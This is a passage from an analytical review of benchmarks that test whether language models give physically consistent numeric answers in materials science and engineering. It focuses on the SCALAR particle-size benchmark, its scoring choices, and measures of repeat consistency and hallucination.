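Titanium dioxide, which has the lowest compliance score, shows what the ratios can detect. Polat and colleagues say they used anatase, a form of the mineral with two equal edges. The models' average errors on those edges were about 52% and 20%, but they would be the same if both the reference cell and the replies had two equal edges. The illustrated cell also holds 24 atoms, which matches brookite, a rarer form with edges of about 9.18, 5.45 and 5.15 Å. A model that described rutile, the most common form, would miss these edges by 50%, 16% and 42%, close to the reported 52%, 20% and 52%. The reference cell therefore seems to be brookite, while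 most replies described rutile. These cells differ in shape as well as size, so the ratio checks fail. If the coordinates in the prompt also came from brookite, as the atom counts suggest, the ratios detected a real error by the models.

### Limits that need no reference value

The *Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark* (2026) includes a program that looks for numeric bounds in the question, such as a maximum load, and flags an answer that exceeds them. If the program can't interpret a condition, a grader with a scoring guide makes the judgement instead. The program's check needs only the question and the answer, so it would work even on a problem nobody had solved.

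*ConstraintBench* (2026) gives models planning problems with many constraints and tests whether their plans are feasible and whether they are optimal. A program checks each plan against every constraint and recalculates its total cost or benefit instead of relying on the model's figure. Neither step requires a known solution. The optimality test does need a reference value, because a plan must come within 0.1% of the best result found by Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program. The feasibility test is strict but coarse, since a plan fails whether it breaks one constraint or all of them.

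*Do VLMs Reason Like Engineers?* (Wasiq, Tawseeq and colleagues, 2026) combines a physical check with conventional grading. Its benchmark has 696 engineering problems with diagrams, in subjects such as thermodynamics and fluid mechanics. A second language model grades eight stages of each solution from 0 to 10, and a formula combines the grades into an overall score. For the final answer, there is no deduction for an error of up to 5%, a 4-point deduction for an error of 5% to 10% and a 7-point deduction for a larger one. The grading model also checks for impossible results, such as a negative absolute temperature, an efficiency above 100% or a violation of energy conservation. Any such result lowers the overall score by 10%, and an impossible final answer also limits the grade for that stage to 2.

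These penalties are mild. Suppose a solution is perfect in seven stages but ends with a negative absolute temperature. The eight grades average 9.0, and the 10% deduction lowers the score to 8.1. If the final temperature were possible but 11% too high, the overall score would be 9.1. A real grader would probably deduct points in the earlier stages too, but under the formula alone, an impossible answer scores only one point lower than a moderately inaccurate one. By comparison, unnecessary length can lower a solution's score by up to half.

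Of the two models Wasiq and colleagues tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash did better, averaging 2.87 out of 10. Without the checks for completeness, length and physical possibility, its average rose to 4.75. The researchers do not report the effect of the physical check alone, but failing it lowers a solution's score by only 10%. Even if every solution had failed, removing that check could have raised the average only to 2.87 / 0.9, or 3.19. At least 83% of the increase must therefore come from removing the other two checks.

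Nine students with engineering backgrounds reviewed the grades, and their scores for the physical check had a correlation of 0.974 with the automatic scores. This is weak evidence that the check is accurate, because the students saw each automatic grade before saying whether it was too high or too low. The researchers then converted their replies into adjustments of at most 2 points, so the two sets of scores could hardly have differed much. The grading model also receives the correct solution when it checks for impossible results, although recognising a negative absolute temperature doesn't require it.

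### Asking models to find the violations

Researchers can also test whether a model can find violations itself. *PS-HalluBench* (Chowdhury, Rahman and Li, 2026) contains 200 questions about electrical power networks, 40 in each of five categories. In one category, the model receives a description of a network and must say which components exceed their limits on voltage, load or reactive power, which generators supply to help maintain voltage. The researchers worked out the correct list with a program that solves the network's equations. A reply fails if it misses a violation, reports one that doesn't exist or names the wrong component.

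Ten models answered every question without tools, and two researchers graded the replies without knowing which model had written them.

| Category | Correct replies, all ten models | Correct replies, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding limit violations | 21.75% | 62.5% |
| Network connections | 30.0% | 70% |
| Numeric calculation, mostly within 2% | 31.0% | 60% |
| Recognising false premises | 55.25% | 87.5% |
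| Recognising missing information | 58.75% | 87.5% |
| All questions | 39.35% | 73.5% |

GPT-5.4 was the strongest of the ten models tested, though OpenAI had released newer models by the time the benchmark appeared in November 2026. Seven of the others were small, with 27 billion parameters or fewer, which pulls down the averages.

The 21.75% figure measures how often models correctly diagnose a network, not how often they give impossible answers. Diagnosing a network usually requires calculating its voltages and currents first. As Chowdhury and colleagues note, a wrong reply may come from an error in the calculation, in the comparison with the limits, or in both. GPT-5.4 did about equally well on the numeric questions and the violation questions, so its results give little evidence that checking limits is a separate weakness.

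In a second experiment, the researchers used the solver to help GPT-5.4 find the best places for one to three small generators in a network. On its own, the model succeeded in only 8 of 40 cases. The researchers then let it submit up to ten proposals to the solver, which returned the power losses and any violations but not the best solution. The model succeeded in 17 cases when it submitted all ten proposals in one batch, and in 28 when it submitted two in each of five rounds and could learn from earlier results. Not all of the improvement is due to the model's reasoning, since a simple rule for choosing locations, with the same solver, found the best answer in 22 cases. But the experiment shows that a check can improve answers without a reference value, because the researchers needed the true optimum only to grade the results.

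*PHYSDOX* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well six models review plans for biomedical measurements. Experts labelled 683 plans as valid, slightly flawed or fatally flawed, and the models had to reproduce the labels. One plan records muscle signals with frequencies of up to 500 hertz by taking 500 samples per second. This cannot work, because the sampling rate must be more than twice the highest frequency, which here means over 1,000 samples per second.

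The best result was a macro-F1 of 53.0 out of 100, a score that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and weights the three labels equally. A simple search for suspicious keywords, tuned on the same plans, reached 43.0. In its best configuration, a model missed 20.2% of the fatal flaws, usually by calling them minor. Across all prompting methods, the models wrongly flagged about 21% of valid plans.

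The models also did the task with a report from a program that checked some of the calculable rules, such as the sampling rate. With the report, false alarms on valid plans fell from 23.2% to 14.4%, but the average share of fatal flaws they caught also fell, from 59.3% to 53.6%. The program could not check some constraints, including certain limits on noise, temperature and delay. A report with no violations may have made the models less likely to flag flaws that it did not cover.

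These benchmarks differ in what a program or grader must know before it can reject an answer.

| Check | What it needs besides the answer | Reference value needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Both xCrysAlloys scores (Polat and colleagues) | The crystal's recorded properties | Yes |
| Rejecting a negative density or absolute temperature | A general physical limit | No |
| Stated bounds (*Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark*) | The question | No |
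| Feasible plans (*ConstraintBench*) | The constraints in the question | No |
| Optimal plans (*ConstraintBench*) | The best known result | Yes |
| Impossible results (Wasiq and colleagues) | Physical laws, though the grader also sees the solution | No |
| Finding limit violations (Chowdhury and colleagues) | The correct list of violations | Yes, a list rather than a number |
| Flaws in measurement plans (*PHYSDOX*) | An expert's label | Yes, a label rather than a number |

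### Questions with no valid number

Some questions have no reference value because no correct number exists. *What do Large Language Models know about materials?* (Ehrenhofer, Wallmersperger and Cuniberti, 2025) tested small models on the melting temperatures of the chemical elements. Larger models gave more correct values, but the models always gave a melting temperature for helium, which has none at normal pressure because it stays liquid however cold it gets. They also gave melting temperatures for elements that decay too quickly for anyone to measure one.

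Relative error can't capture this mistake because there is no correct value to compare the answer with. A range check would also miss it, because any positive temperature looks possible. The checker has to know in advance that the question has no numeric answer. The prompt may have encouraged the mistake, because it began with two examples that had numeric answers, the value of pi and the melting temperature of ice. Ehrenhofer and colleagues suggest telling the model to write "NaN", short for "not a number", when no value exists. Their models had between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters and no training as assistants, so the result is weak evidence about current chatbots.

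*Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) pairs flawed mechanics problems with valid versions. One of its scoring rules gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for saying that the problem cannot be solved and −9 for a wrong answer. On one set of 20 pairs, Claude Opus 5 solved all 20 valid problems but scored −151, which means it also answered 19 of the 20 flawed ones. Claude Opus 5.5 solved the same 20 valid problems and scored 20, so it answered none of the flawed ones. A test with only valid problems would have rated the two models as equal.

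The prompt in that test did not tell either model about the penalty. When the prompt stated it, Opus 5's score rose to −97 on the same set. On another set of 18 pairs, its score rose from −63 to 18, the highest possible.

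## Changing particle size and checking the trend: the SCALAR benchmark

*SCALAR*, released by Polat and colleagues in early 2026, asks models about the same crystal at many sizes, because a wrong trend shows up only across several answers. It scores each answer's error and how the answers change with size. Polat and colleagues conclude that changing the size exposes breakdowns in physical reasoning that accuracy does not capture. Their published scores support this for agreement between repeated answers, but much less for hallucination or the trend itself.

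### Cutting particles from crystals

Polat and colleagues selected crystals largely for their potential to store hydrogen, which makes up 55% of the atoms in the dataset. For each crystal, they copied the primitive cell 20 times along each edge to make a large block, then kept every atom within a distance R of a chosen centre, with R ranging from 10 to 30 Å. The atoms keep their positions from the perfect crystal, so the particles have no defects, disorder or thermal motion, and the quantities in the benchmark come from geometry alone. The researchers list all of this among their limitations and add that results from so many hydrogen-rich crystals may not apply to others.

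The block should be wider than the largest particle, which is 60 Å across. But the shortest cell edge in the dataset is 2.884 Å, so 20 copies span only 57.7 Å. The largest particles of the crystal with that edge would be missing some atoms at the sides unless the code used a bigger block.

Few particles seem to have lost many atoms, since the average atom count still rises about 27-fold as R increases from 10 to 30 Å, in proportion to R³.

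Anyone can check a model's answers against this cubic growth without knowing either true count. If a model answers 400 atoms at a radius of 10 Å and 1,200 at 30 Å, its count correctly rises with the radius, but it only triples when it should grow about 27-fold.

Polat and colleagues describe atom count as growing approximately linearly with particle size, with a correlation of 0.967 and an average rise of 478 atoms per ångström. Fitting a straight line to perfectly cubic growth at 10, 12, 14 and so on up to 30 Å gives exactly these figures. That line also predicts about −870 atoms for the average 10 Å particle. A high correlation between answers and particle size is therefore weak evidence that the answers follow the right law.

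The benchmark reserves radii of 13, 15, 17, 20, 24 and 27 Å for ordinary testing and calls them in-distribution. Radii of 10, 11, 29 and 30 Å are out-of-distribution, and the remaining sizes form a training set. These labels mean less for the language models, which Polat and colleagues tested without further training, than for a program that learns from the training sizes. If the prompt contains no examples, nothing makes 30 Å less familiar than 27 Å, and the two test groups differ only in size. The average volume of a sphere is 1.55 times as large in the out-of-distribution group, which explains many of the results.

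The researchers also rotated the particles to reach a total of about 100,000 structures. Rotation changes the coordinates but none of the quantities in the questions, so they acknowledge that it mainly tests how robustly a model reads text.

### Tasks, models and prompts

In the first task, a model receives a crystal file and a radius and predicts properties of the particle, including its density, its volume and the average distance between neighbouring atoms. The second task is the same, except that the model is instructed to reason step by step from physical principles first, which is known as chain-of-thought prompting. In the third task, inverse retrieval, the model receives a particle's properties and must choose which of three or five crystal files the particle came from.

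Polat and colleagues tested ten models: Claude 3 Haiku, Seed 1.6 Flash, DeepSeek v3.2, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, LLaMA 4 Maverick, Ministral 14B, Nemotron 3 Nano 30B, GPT-5 Mini, o3-mini and Grok 4.1 Fast. Many are the smaller, cheaper models in their families. In the first task, the prompt contained zero, one or three worked examples.

The number of distinct questions was much smaller than 100,000. Every parse-failure percentage for the first task is a multiple of 1/273, which is consistent with testing 13 crystals at 21 radii each. If so, each model's in-distribution score would be based on 78 questions and its out-of-distribution score on 52.

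### How the scores work

The benchmark reports several scores for each model.

| Score | What it measures | Better |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate | Constraint violations, such as negative densities or volumes outside set bounds, and disagreement among repeated answers | Lower |
| Consistency | Average standard deviation of the numbers over five identical queries | Lower |
| Reasoning | Rank correlation between predicted and true changes with radius, minus a penalty for the size of the errors in those changes | Higher |
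| Accuracy | Mean absolute error over density, volume and neighbour distance | Lower |
| Parse errors | Share of outputs without a valid structured answer | Lower |

In this benchmark, "consistency" means repeat agreement and "reasoning" measures the trend. Neither tests whether a model's mass, volume and density fit together.

The hallucination rate is the hardest score to interpret. Polat and colleagues do not state the volume bounds or how much disagreement counts as a failure, and instead refer readers to their code repository. If the bounds lie close to the true volume, the score is partly another measure of error, as in their earlier work. It also overlaps with the consistency score, and the researchers acknowledge that this overlap could count the same failure twice.

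There is a further problem with its scale. The researchers say they transformed every score in the first two tasks except parse errors, using

reported score = log₁₀(x + 1)

where x is the original value. A rate can't exceed 1, so after this transformation it can't exceed log₁₀ 2, or 0.301. Yet the reported hallucination scores go up to 0.763. They may be rates that escaped the transformation, in which case 0.763 means 76%. Or they may be transformed counts, in which case 0.763 corresponds to 4.8 violations per question, close to the maximum if each of the five repeats can count once. The order of the models is the same either way, but the size of the differences between them is not.

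The transformation also makes large differences in accuracy look small. Claude 3 Haiku's score of 4.318 is about 1.5 times GPT-5 Mini's 2.853, but the underlying errors are 20,800 and 712, a ratio of 29. Almost all of the error comes from volume. If each of GPT-5 Mini's densities were off by a further 10 grams per cubic centimetre, which is more than the density of iron, its score would rise only from 2.853 to 2.855.

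The trend score compares changes rather than the values themselves. Suppose it uses the changes between neighbouring radii. For spheres with the six in-distribution radii, the volume rises by 4,934, 6,442, 12,931, 24,396 and 24,542 Å³. The gaps between the radii are 2, 2, 3, 4 and 3 Å, and a model that wrongly adds the same volume for every ångström would produce increases proportional to those gaps. The rank correlation between these increases and the true ones is 0.79. Much of this apparent agreement comes from the uneven spacing, because a longer gap produces a larger increase under almost any rule.

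A rank correlation also ignores the size of the changes, which is presumably why the researchers subtract a penalty for the average error in them. A low score can therefore mean that the changes are in the wrong order or that they are in the right order but far too large. The researchers don't state how large the penalty is.

### What accuracy already shows

The table below gives the results with no examples in the prompt. Error and repeat spread have been converted back from logarithms. "ID" means in-distribution and "OOD" means out-of-distribution. The growth columns show how many times larger the OOD figure is than the ID figure.

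| Model | Hallucination score, ID / OOD | Mean error, ID | Growth in error | Repeat spread, ID | Growth in spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.135 / 0.166 | 712 | 1.7 | 16 | 36 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.206 / 0.230 | 961 | 1.6 | 173 | 2.4 |
| o3-mini | 0.392 / 0.406 | 1,190 | 1.3 | 691 | 1.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 0.153 / 0.161 | 3,430 | 1.5 | 519 | 1.5 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 0.652 / 0.647 | 11,400 | 1.6 | 6,700 | 1.6 |
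| Seed 1.6 Flash | 0.714 / 0.716 | 14,900 | 1.6 | 7,550 | 1.5 |
| Ministral 14B | 0.738 / 0.738 | 17,700 | 1.6 | 449 | 1.5 |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0.722 / 0.691 | 17,900 | 1.6 | 500 | 1.5 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.763 / 0.747 | 20,800 | 1.6 | 27 | 1.5 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 0.494 / 0.493 | 100,000 or more | – | 8,020 | 1.6 |

The hallucination scores do not rise sharply at out-of-distribution sizes, although Polat and colleagues write that hallucination rates and inconsistency "increase sharply" there, even where accuracy declines only modestly. The scores rise by an average of 0.003 over the ten models. The largest rise is 0.031, for GPT-5 Mini, and LLaMA 4 Maverick's score falls by the same amount. Of the 30 comparisons across all three prompt types, 14 show a rise, 14 a fall and two no change.

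For eight of the ten models, the spread of repeated answers grows by a factor of 1.5 to 1.62, close to the 1.55-fold growth in average particle volume. If a model's answers always varied by the same percentage, their spread would grow in proportion to the volume. Errors also grow by a factor of 1.55 to 1.58 for six models. Relative to the size of the answer, most models are therefore about as accurate, and about as consistent across repeated answers, at the unfamiliar sizes as at the familiar ones.

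GPT-5 Mini is the clearest exception. With no examples in the prompt, its error grows by a factor of 1.7, only slightly more than volume does, while its repeat spread grows by a factor of 36, from 16 to 573. Error alone does not show this. The result depends heavily on the prompt. With one example, the spread is already 346 at the middle, in-distribution sizes and grows by only a quarter, to 432, at the other sizes. The initial 16 is unusual because it means GPT-5 Mini gave almost identical answers at the middle sizes when it had no examples. With one example, its spread at those sizes was about 20 times larger, yet its error fell slightly, from 712 to 657.

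Claude 3 Haiku has the second-best repeat agreement of the ten models but the worst hallucination score and the second-worst accuracy. Its repeated answers differed from each other by 27 on average but missed the true value by 20,800. Since its repeats agree so well, its high hallucination score probably comes from answers outside the benchmark's bounds.

But the average error does show Claude 3 Haiku's failure, and it is enough to separate the models that can do the task from those that can't. Suppose a model answered zero for every volume and got everything else right. If the three quantities have equal weight in the average, its in-distribution error would be about 12,100, a third of the average sphere's volume. Claude 3 Haiku, LLaMA 4 Maverick, Ministral 14B and Seed 1.6 Flash all had larger errors, and DeepSeek v3.2's was only slightly smaller. By the same calculation, GPT-5 Mini's error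 amounts to about 6% of the average volume.

The rank correlations between the scores show the same pattern. With no examples in the prompt, the correlation between the models' accuracy and hallucination rankings is 0.77. Nemotron 3 Nano causes most of the disagreement, and without it the correlation is 0.93. Its error is at the researchers' cap of 100,000, and only 30 of its 273 outputs could be included in the calculation. With one example, the correlation over all ten models is 0.85, and with three it is 0.94.

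The trend score also follows accuracy closely, although Polat and colleagues describe it as frequently decoupled from accuracy and hallucination. With no examples, the correlation is 0.80, or 0.98 if Nemotron is excluded. The penalty for large errors may partly explain this. The trend score doesn't get worse at the out-of-distribution sizes either, and six of the ten models score slightly higher there.

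Repeat agreement, by contrast, has a correlation of only 0.36 with accuracy. On this evidence, accuracy is a good predictor of how often the benchmark flags a model's answers, but a weak predictor of how much those answers vary. These correlations compare models, and a model with a good average may still break the trend for particular crystals. Polat and colleagues report that, with no examples, the error in neighbour distance for LiCaH₃ increased by more than 30% at the out-of-distribution sizes, whereas for the best crystals it typically changed by less than 3%. With three examples, errors in extrapolating the density of KTiH₃ still exceeded 50%. Averaging over crystals would hide these failures. The researchers found them by examining the error for each crystal and property, without a separate test of physical consistency.

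### Outputs that the program could not read

The lowest hallucination score in the benchmark is 0.013, which Grok 4.1 Fast achieved with one example in the prompt. The program could not parse 94.14% of the model's outputs in that test, so the score covers only the remaining 16 of 273. With three examples, the program could parse only 10 outputs, the hallucination score rose to 0.213, and Polat and colleagues report no figure for the model's repeat agreement.

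How a benchmark counts unreadable outputs can reverse the ranking. If the hallucination scores are rates and every parse failure counts as a failed answer, Grok's failure rate with one example is about 94%. GPT-5 Mini would then come first with about 10%, followed by Gemini 3 Flash Preview with about 14%. Counting parse failures this way suits automatic systems, where a program must be able to read every answer, but a person reading the replies may find a correct number in an output that the program rejected.

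The failures also depend on the task. In the retrieval task with three candidates, the program failed to read only 1.76% of Grok's outputs and 1.54% of Nemotron's. Ministral 14B's failure rate instead rose from 7.69% in the first task without examples to 74.18% in retrieval. A parse failure may therefore reflect how a model handles a particular format rather than what it knows about crystals. Polat and colleagues acknowledge that excluding these outputs may bias their results. The bias could go in either direction, since the remaining outputs may answer easier or harder questions than the excluded ones.

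### Step-by-step reasoning and retrieval

Step-by-step reasoning reduced errors for all ten models when the prompt contained three examples, and for most of them when it contained one. Its effect on repeat agreement was less predictable. Agreement improved overall with one example, but several models became much less consistent with three. The trend score rose overall in both cases, although it fell sharply for several models with one example.

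Polat and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off in which explicit reasoning can strengthen the trend but make answers less stable. Another possible explanation, which they raise in their limitations, is that asking for reasoning may disturb the output format, making it hard to attribute an improvement to better physical understanding. If different outputs are readable with and without reasoning, the two averages cover different questions. Some models, such as o3-mini, also reason before answering even when not asked to, so the comparison does not separate answers with reasoning from answers without it.

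In the retrieval task, the benchmark records whether the model chose the correct crystal. It also measures how close the choice was, because a wrong crystal may have nearly the same properties as the right one:

physical distance = ‖target properties − properties of the chosen crystal‖ / ‖target properties‖

physical regret = distance of the chosen crystal − smallest distance among the candidates

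The double bars mean the length of a vector, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Regret is useful when no candidate is a perfect match. Here the correct crystal is always among the candidates, at distance zero, so regret equals distance in every row of the results. Accuracy by majority vote over repeated answers also equals ordinary accuracy in every row, so regret and majority-vote accuracy add no information.

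| Model | Correct, 3 candidates, ID / OOD | Correct, 5 candidates, ID / OOD | Distance, 5 candidates, ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 33% | 20% | – |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 80.8% / 79.3% | 75.3% / 66.4% | 0.277 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 72.6% / 67.8% | 62.2% / 57.3% | 0.290 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 72.3% / 64.5% | 62.4% / 59.6% | 0.114 |
| o3-mini | 67.2% / 62.9% | 53.7% / 49.0% | 0.324 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 33.0% / 33.9% | 23.5% / 18.5% | 0.431 |

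Claude 3 Haiku did no better than chance. Grok chose correctly most often, but its wrong choices were much further from the target than Nemotron's. Correct choices have a distance of zero, so dividing the average distance by the share of wrong choices gives the average distance of a wrong choice. With five in-distribution candidates, this is 1.12 for Grok and 0.30 for Nemotron. The distance score therefore separates near misses from serious errors, which accuracy alone cannot do, but calculating it requires reference values.

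Here too, out-of-distribution sizes lowered accuracy only modestly, by about three percentage points on average across the ten models, whether there were three or five candidates. The effect is probably small because density and neighbour distance hardly depend on a particle's size. A model can match them to the crystal files without working out how the particle grows, so this task is a weaker test of trends than the first one.

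### Formulas and graph networks

The questions in the first task have simple approximate solutions. The volume is that of a sphere, 4πR³/3, and dividing it by the volume each atom takes up in the crystal gives the number of atoms. In gold each atom takes up 16.96 Å³, so a sphere with a radius of 10 Å should contain 4,189 / 16.96, or about 247 atoms. The actual count is 249.

Polat and colleagues tested formulas of this kind and found average errors of 1.9% for neighbour distance, 14.7% for volume, 30.3% for mass and 35.3% for density. They conclude that formulas are adequate only for intensive properties, which do not depend on the amount of material. But density is an intensive property, and its error was the largest, more than twice the error for volume, which does depend on the amount of material.

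The volume error may largely come from how the particle's boundary is defined. The researchers describe the dataset using the volume of the convex hull, the tightest surface without dents that encloses all the atoms. At 10 Å this averages 3,251 Å³, so the sphere formula overestimates it by 29%. At 30 Å the hull averages 107,352 Å³ and the overestimate is only 5%. If the hull volumes are the reference values, using the sphere formula correctly would typically produce an error of around 15%. The same mismatch would add to the density error, but it can't explain the mass error, which is surprisingly large given how well the formula works for gold.

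This matters for the best language models too. On the same assumption, a model that calculated 4πR³/3 would miss the volume by 938 Å³ on average at 10 Å and by 5,745 Å³ at 30 Å. Averaging each of these with two negligible errors gives 313 and 1,915. With no examples, GPT-5 Mini, Grok and o3-mini had in-distribution errors between 712 and 1,190, which is inside this range, so they may have applied the sphere formula and lost points mainly for using a different boundary. Worked examples would reveal the benchmark's convention, which may be one reason all but one of the models had smaller errors with three examples. Among the stronger models, Gemini 3 Flash Preview improved the most, with its error falling from 3,430 to 446.

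The researchers also trained graph neural networks, which represent atoms as points linked to their neighbours, on the particles' coordinates. These networks learned from the training sizes, so the other sizes were out-of-distribution for them in the usual sense, and the change of size had a much larger effect. The average error in atom count rose from 106% to 313% for E(3)NN and from 185% to 464% for CGCNN. These networks are a weak baseline, because a program can get the atom count from the coordinates by counting the atoms. The formulas are a better baseline, and some language models appear to match them.

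### Other ways to measure a trend

Trend scores differ in how they treat small reversals and answers that do not change at all. Fluri and colleagues, in their tests on sporting records, converted the rank correlation ρ into a violation score:

violation = (1 − ρ) / 2

This is 0 when the forecasts are in the right order and 1 when they are completely reversed. The three models from the earlier example, with rank correlations of 1, 0.5 and −1, would score 0, 0.25 and 1. Unlike the *SCALAR* score, it includes no penalty for the size of the errors.

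A stricter measure is the share of curves that never move in the wrong direction. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) used it to study preferences rather than physical quantities. The study wrote seven versions of each of 100 statements, from least to most desirable, and measured how often a model preferred each version to a fixed alternative. That rate should never fall as the statement becomes more desirable. Across 16 model configurations, only 59.5% of the curves met that condition.

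One small dip is enough to fail, so Ajayi and colleagues added two other measures. The first measures how closely a curve that never falls can fit the data, with 1 as a perfect fit. The average was 0.93, so most of the dips were small. The second, the Jonckheere–Terpstra test, uses the individual trials to check whether the upward trend is stronger than chance would produce. The trend was significant in 77.2% of cases.

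The measures can give very different results. For GLM-4.5 Base, a model without chat training, only 10.1% of curves never fell, but the fit was 0.96. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest share of curves that never fell, 80.1%, and the lowest share with a significant trend, 58.0%. Its average curve was nearly flat, and a flat curve counts as one that never falls. A model that answered 300 atoms at every radius would therefore pass the strict test, so a benchmark of particle sizes should also require the count to rise. *SCALAR* already asks each question five times, which would provide the repeated trials required for a noise test.

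None of these measures tests whether a quantity grows by the right amount. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Use the Scale They Are Given*, Tan, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested this for questions about videos. A question might ask for the speed of a car and supply one known length. Multiplying that length by ten should also multiply the answer by ten. They multiplied the supplied lengths by factors from 0.01 to 100 and plotted the logarithm of each answer against the logarithm of the factor. The slope is 1 for a model that uses the lengths correctly and 0 for one that ignores them.

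Eight models had median slopes between 0.69 and 0.94. A slope of 0.7 means the answer grows by a factor of 5 when it should grow by a factor of 10. All eight were most accurate at the original scale, where objects have their usual sizes, which suggests they relied partly on remembered typical values.

In this test, GLM-4.6V had the third-best accuracy at the original scale but the worst slope, while Gemini 2.5 Flash had the second-worst accuracy but the best slope. The rank correlation between accuracy and slope across the eight models is only 0.07. Eight models is a small sample, but this is better evidence than *SCALAR* provides that a model with a good average can still get the trend wrong, partly because the slope does not include a penalty for error.

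Tan and colleagues also tested knowledge of a physical law separately from its use. They asked two of the models how changing one parameter would affect a result, first as a ratio and then in metres. When the correct ratio was 1, as for the stopping distance of a sliding block whose mass changes, both models always answered that nothing would change. When asked for the distances in metres before and after the change, however, they gave two distances that differed by more than 10% in 95% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 77% for Qwen3-VL-8B.

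The slope would suit *SCALAR* well. On a log-log plot against radius, volume and atom count should have slopes of 3, while density and neighbour distance should have slopes near 0. The benchmark's average atom counts give a slope of log(10,152 / 377) / log 3 = 3.00. A model that increased the atom count in proportion to the radius would have a slope of 1, but this mistake would barely affect the correlation with particle size.

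### Newer models

The *SCALAR* results are for models that are no longer current. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page lists Claude 3 Haiku as retired on 20 April 2026, a few months after the benchmark appeared. There seems to be no published run of *SCALAR* on newer models. Kurban and colleagues tested later models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, but with questions about diffraction patterns, microscope images, spectra and database properties instead of particle size.

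The nearest evidence on trends in recent models comes from *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026). Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro read descriptions of events in worlds with invented physical laws, and had to infer the laws and then predict what would happen in new situations. In the hardest world, none of the 15 runs passed every required stage. The models almost never got the direction of a change wrong, but they often got its ratio wrong because they used the relations of ordinary physics. A score based only on whether answers rise or fall would have missed most of these errors.

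## Repeating and rewording the same question

Trend tests compare a model's answers across different questions. A simpler test is to ask one question several times, or ask for the same quantity in another form, and check whether the answers match. This requires no physical law or reference value.

### Measuring agreement between repeated numbers

Suppose someone asks a model ten times for the band gap of a material, which is the energy an electron needs to break free and carry a current. Band gaps are usually given in electronvolts (eV). The standard deviation shows how far the ten answers typically lie from their average, in the same units. Majority agreement is the share of runs that gave the most common answer. Response entropy takes all the distinct answers into account:

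entropy = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of runs that gave answer i. With natural logarithms, the entropy of ten runs is 0 if all the answers are identical and 2.30 if they are all different. The following invented examples show how the measures can disagree.

| Ten answers (eV) | Standard deviation | Majority agreement | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.50 every time | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 1.50 and 1.51, five times each | 0.005 | 50% | 0.69 |
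| 1.00 and 3.00, five times each | 1.0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 1.50, 1.51 and so on up to 1.59 | 0.029 | 10% | 2.30 |

Entropy and majority agreement suit answers that either match or don't, such as names. Under both measures, 1.50 and 1.51 differ as much as 1.00 and 3.00, and the last row comes out as the least consistent even though its answers span only 0.09 eV. Grouping nearby numbers before counting them solves this, but the result then depends on how wide the groups are.

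As with contradictions between related answers, when answers to the same question differ, at least one must be wrong by at least half the gap between the highest and lowest answers. This minimum error is 1 eV for the answers 1.00 and 3.00, but only 0.045 eV for the last row.

### Band gaps that are stable but wrong

In *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs*, Venugopal, Mahjoubi and Olivetti (2026) tested 25 models on four materials tasks, running each question ten times. In the two tasks with numeric answers, the models received only a chemical formula and had to predict the compound's band gap or its dielectric constant, which describes how strongly a material weakens an electric field inside it.

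Before any training on these tasks, the models gave very similar numbers from run to run, but these were far from the reference values. The root mean square error for band gaps was 1.3 eV for GPT-4.1, the best of the untuned models, and 2.2 eV for Llama-2-13B. The reference values range from 0 to 8 eV. Venugopal and colleagues call this pattern "confident hallucination". In *SCALAR*, Claude 3 Haiku's repeated answers also agreed closely but had large errors.

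The results differed for questions answered in words. When asked which of seven crystal systems a compound belongs to, the untuned models were right only 13% to 39% of the time, and their answers varied between runs. Fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task) made these answers more accurate and more consistent. It also made the numeric answers more accurate, with the best model's error on band gaps at 0.70 eV, but had no consistent effect on their entropy. For band gaps, entropy roughly doubled for GPT-4o and fell by 92% for Zephyr-7B.

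Some of the stability comes from the low sampling temperature of 0.1, which reduces random variation. The low temperature can't be the whole explanation, because answers for the crystal systems varied at the same temperature. The entropy figures are also hard to interpret. The paper's formula counts distinct outputs, but according to its results section, entropy on the numeric tasks comes from the variance. Models can rank differently on these two measures.

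The size of the errors is uncertain too. The reference values come from DFT calculations, which usually underestimate measured band gaps, so some answers may have been closer to experiment than the scores suggest. A formula alone also does not determine a band gap. Diamond and graphite are both pure carbon, but diamond is an insulator and graphite conducts electricity.

A model that answers a question consistently on one day may answer it differently months later. Venugopal and colleagues asked several GPT models the same band gap questions over 18 months. GPT-4's error deviated from its average by up to 9%, and GPT-4o's by up to 43%. They attribute the GPT-4o figure to a change OpenAI made to the service in November 2024.

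Stable errors also occur outside materials science. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) examines wrong answers that a model repeats in every sample. Larger models make far fewer errors that vary between samples, but they make these repeated errors as often as smaller models do, or more often. Four types of error detector all struggled to find the repeated errors.

### Formation energies that scatter but are right

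Answers that vary between samples can still be right. In *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026) tested whether disagreement is a good warning of error. They asked Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek v4 Pro and Qwen3-235B for facts such as a compound's molecular formula or its formation energy, the energy change when the compound forms from its elements. A detector took eight samples at a temperature of 0.7 and flagged the answer unless at least three of them agreed.

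The researchers used this detector to look for errors that a database check had missed. It flagged 94% of Claude Sonnet 5's formation energies, including 94% of the correct ones. Its precision, the share of flagged answers that were wrong, was only 28%. Across the four models, 31% of the formation energies were wrong, so flagging answers at random would have done about as well.

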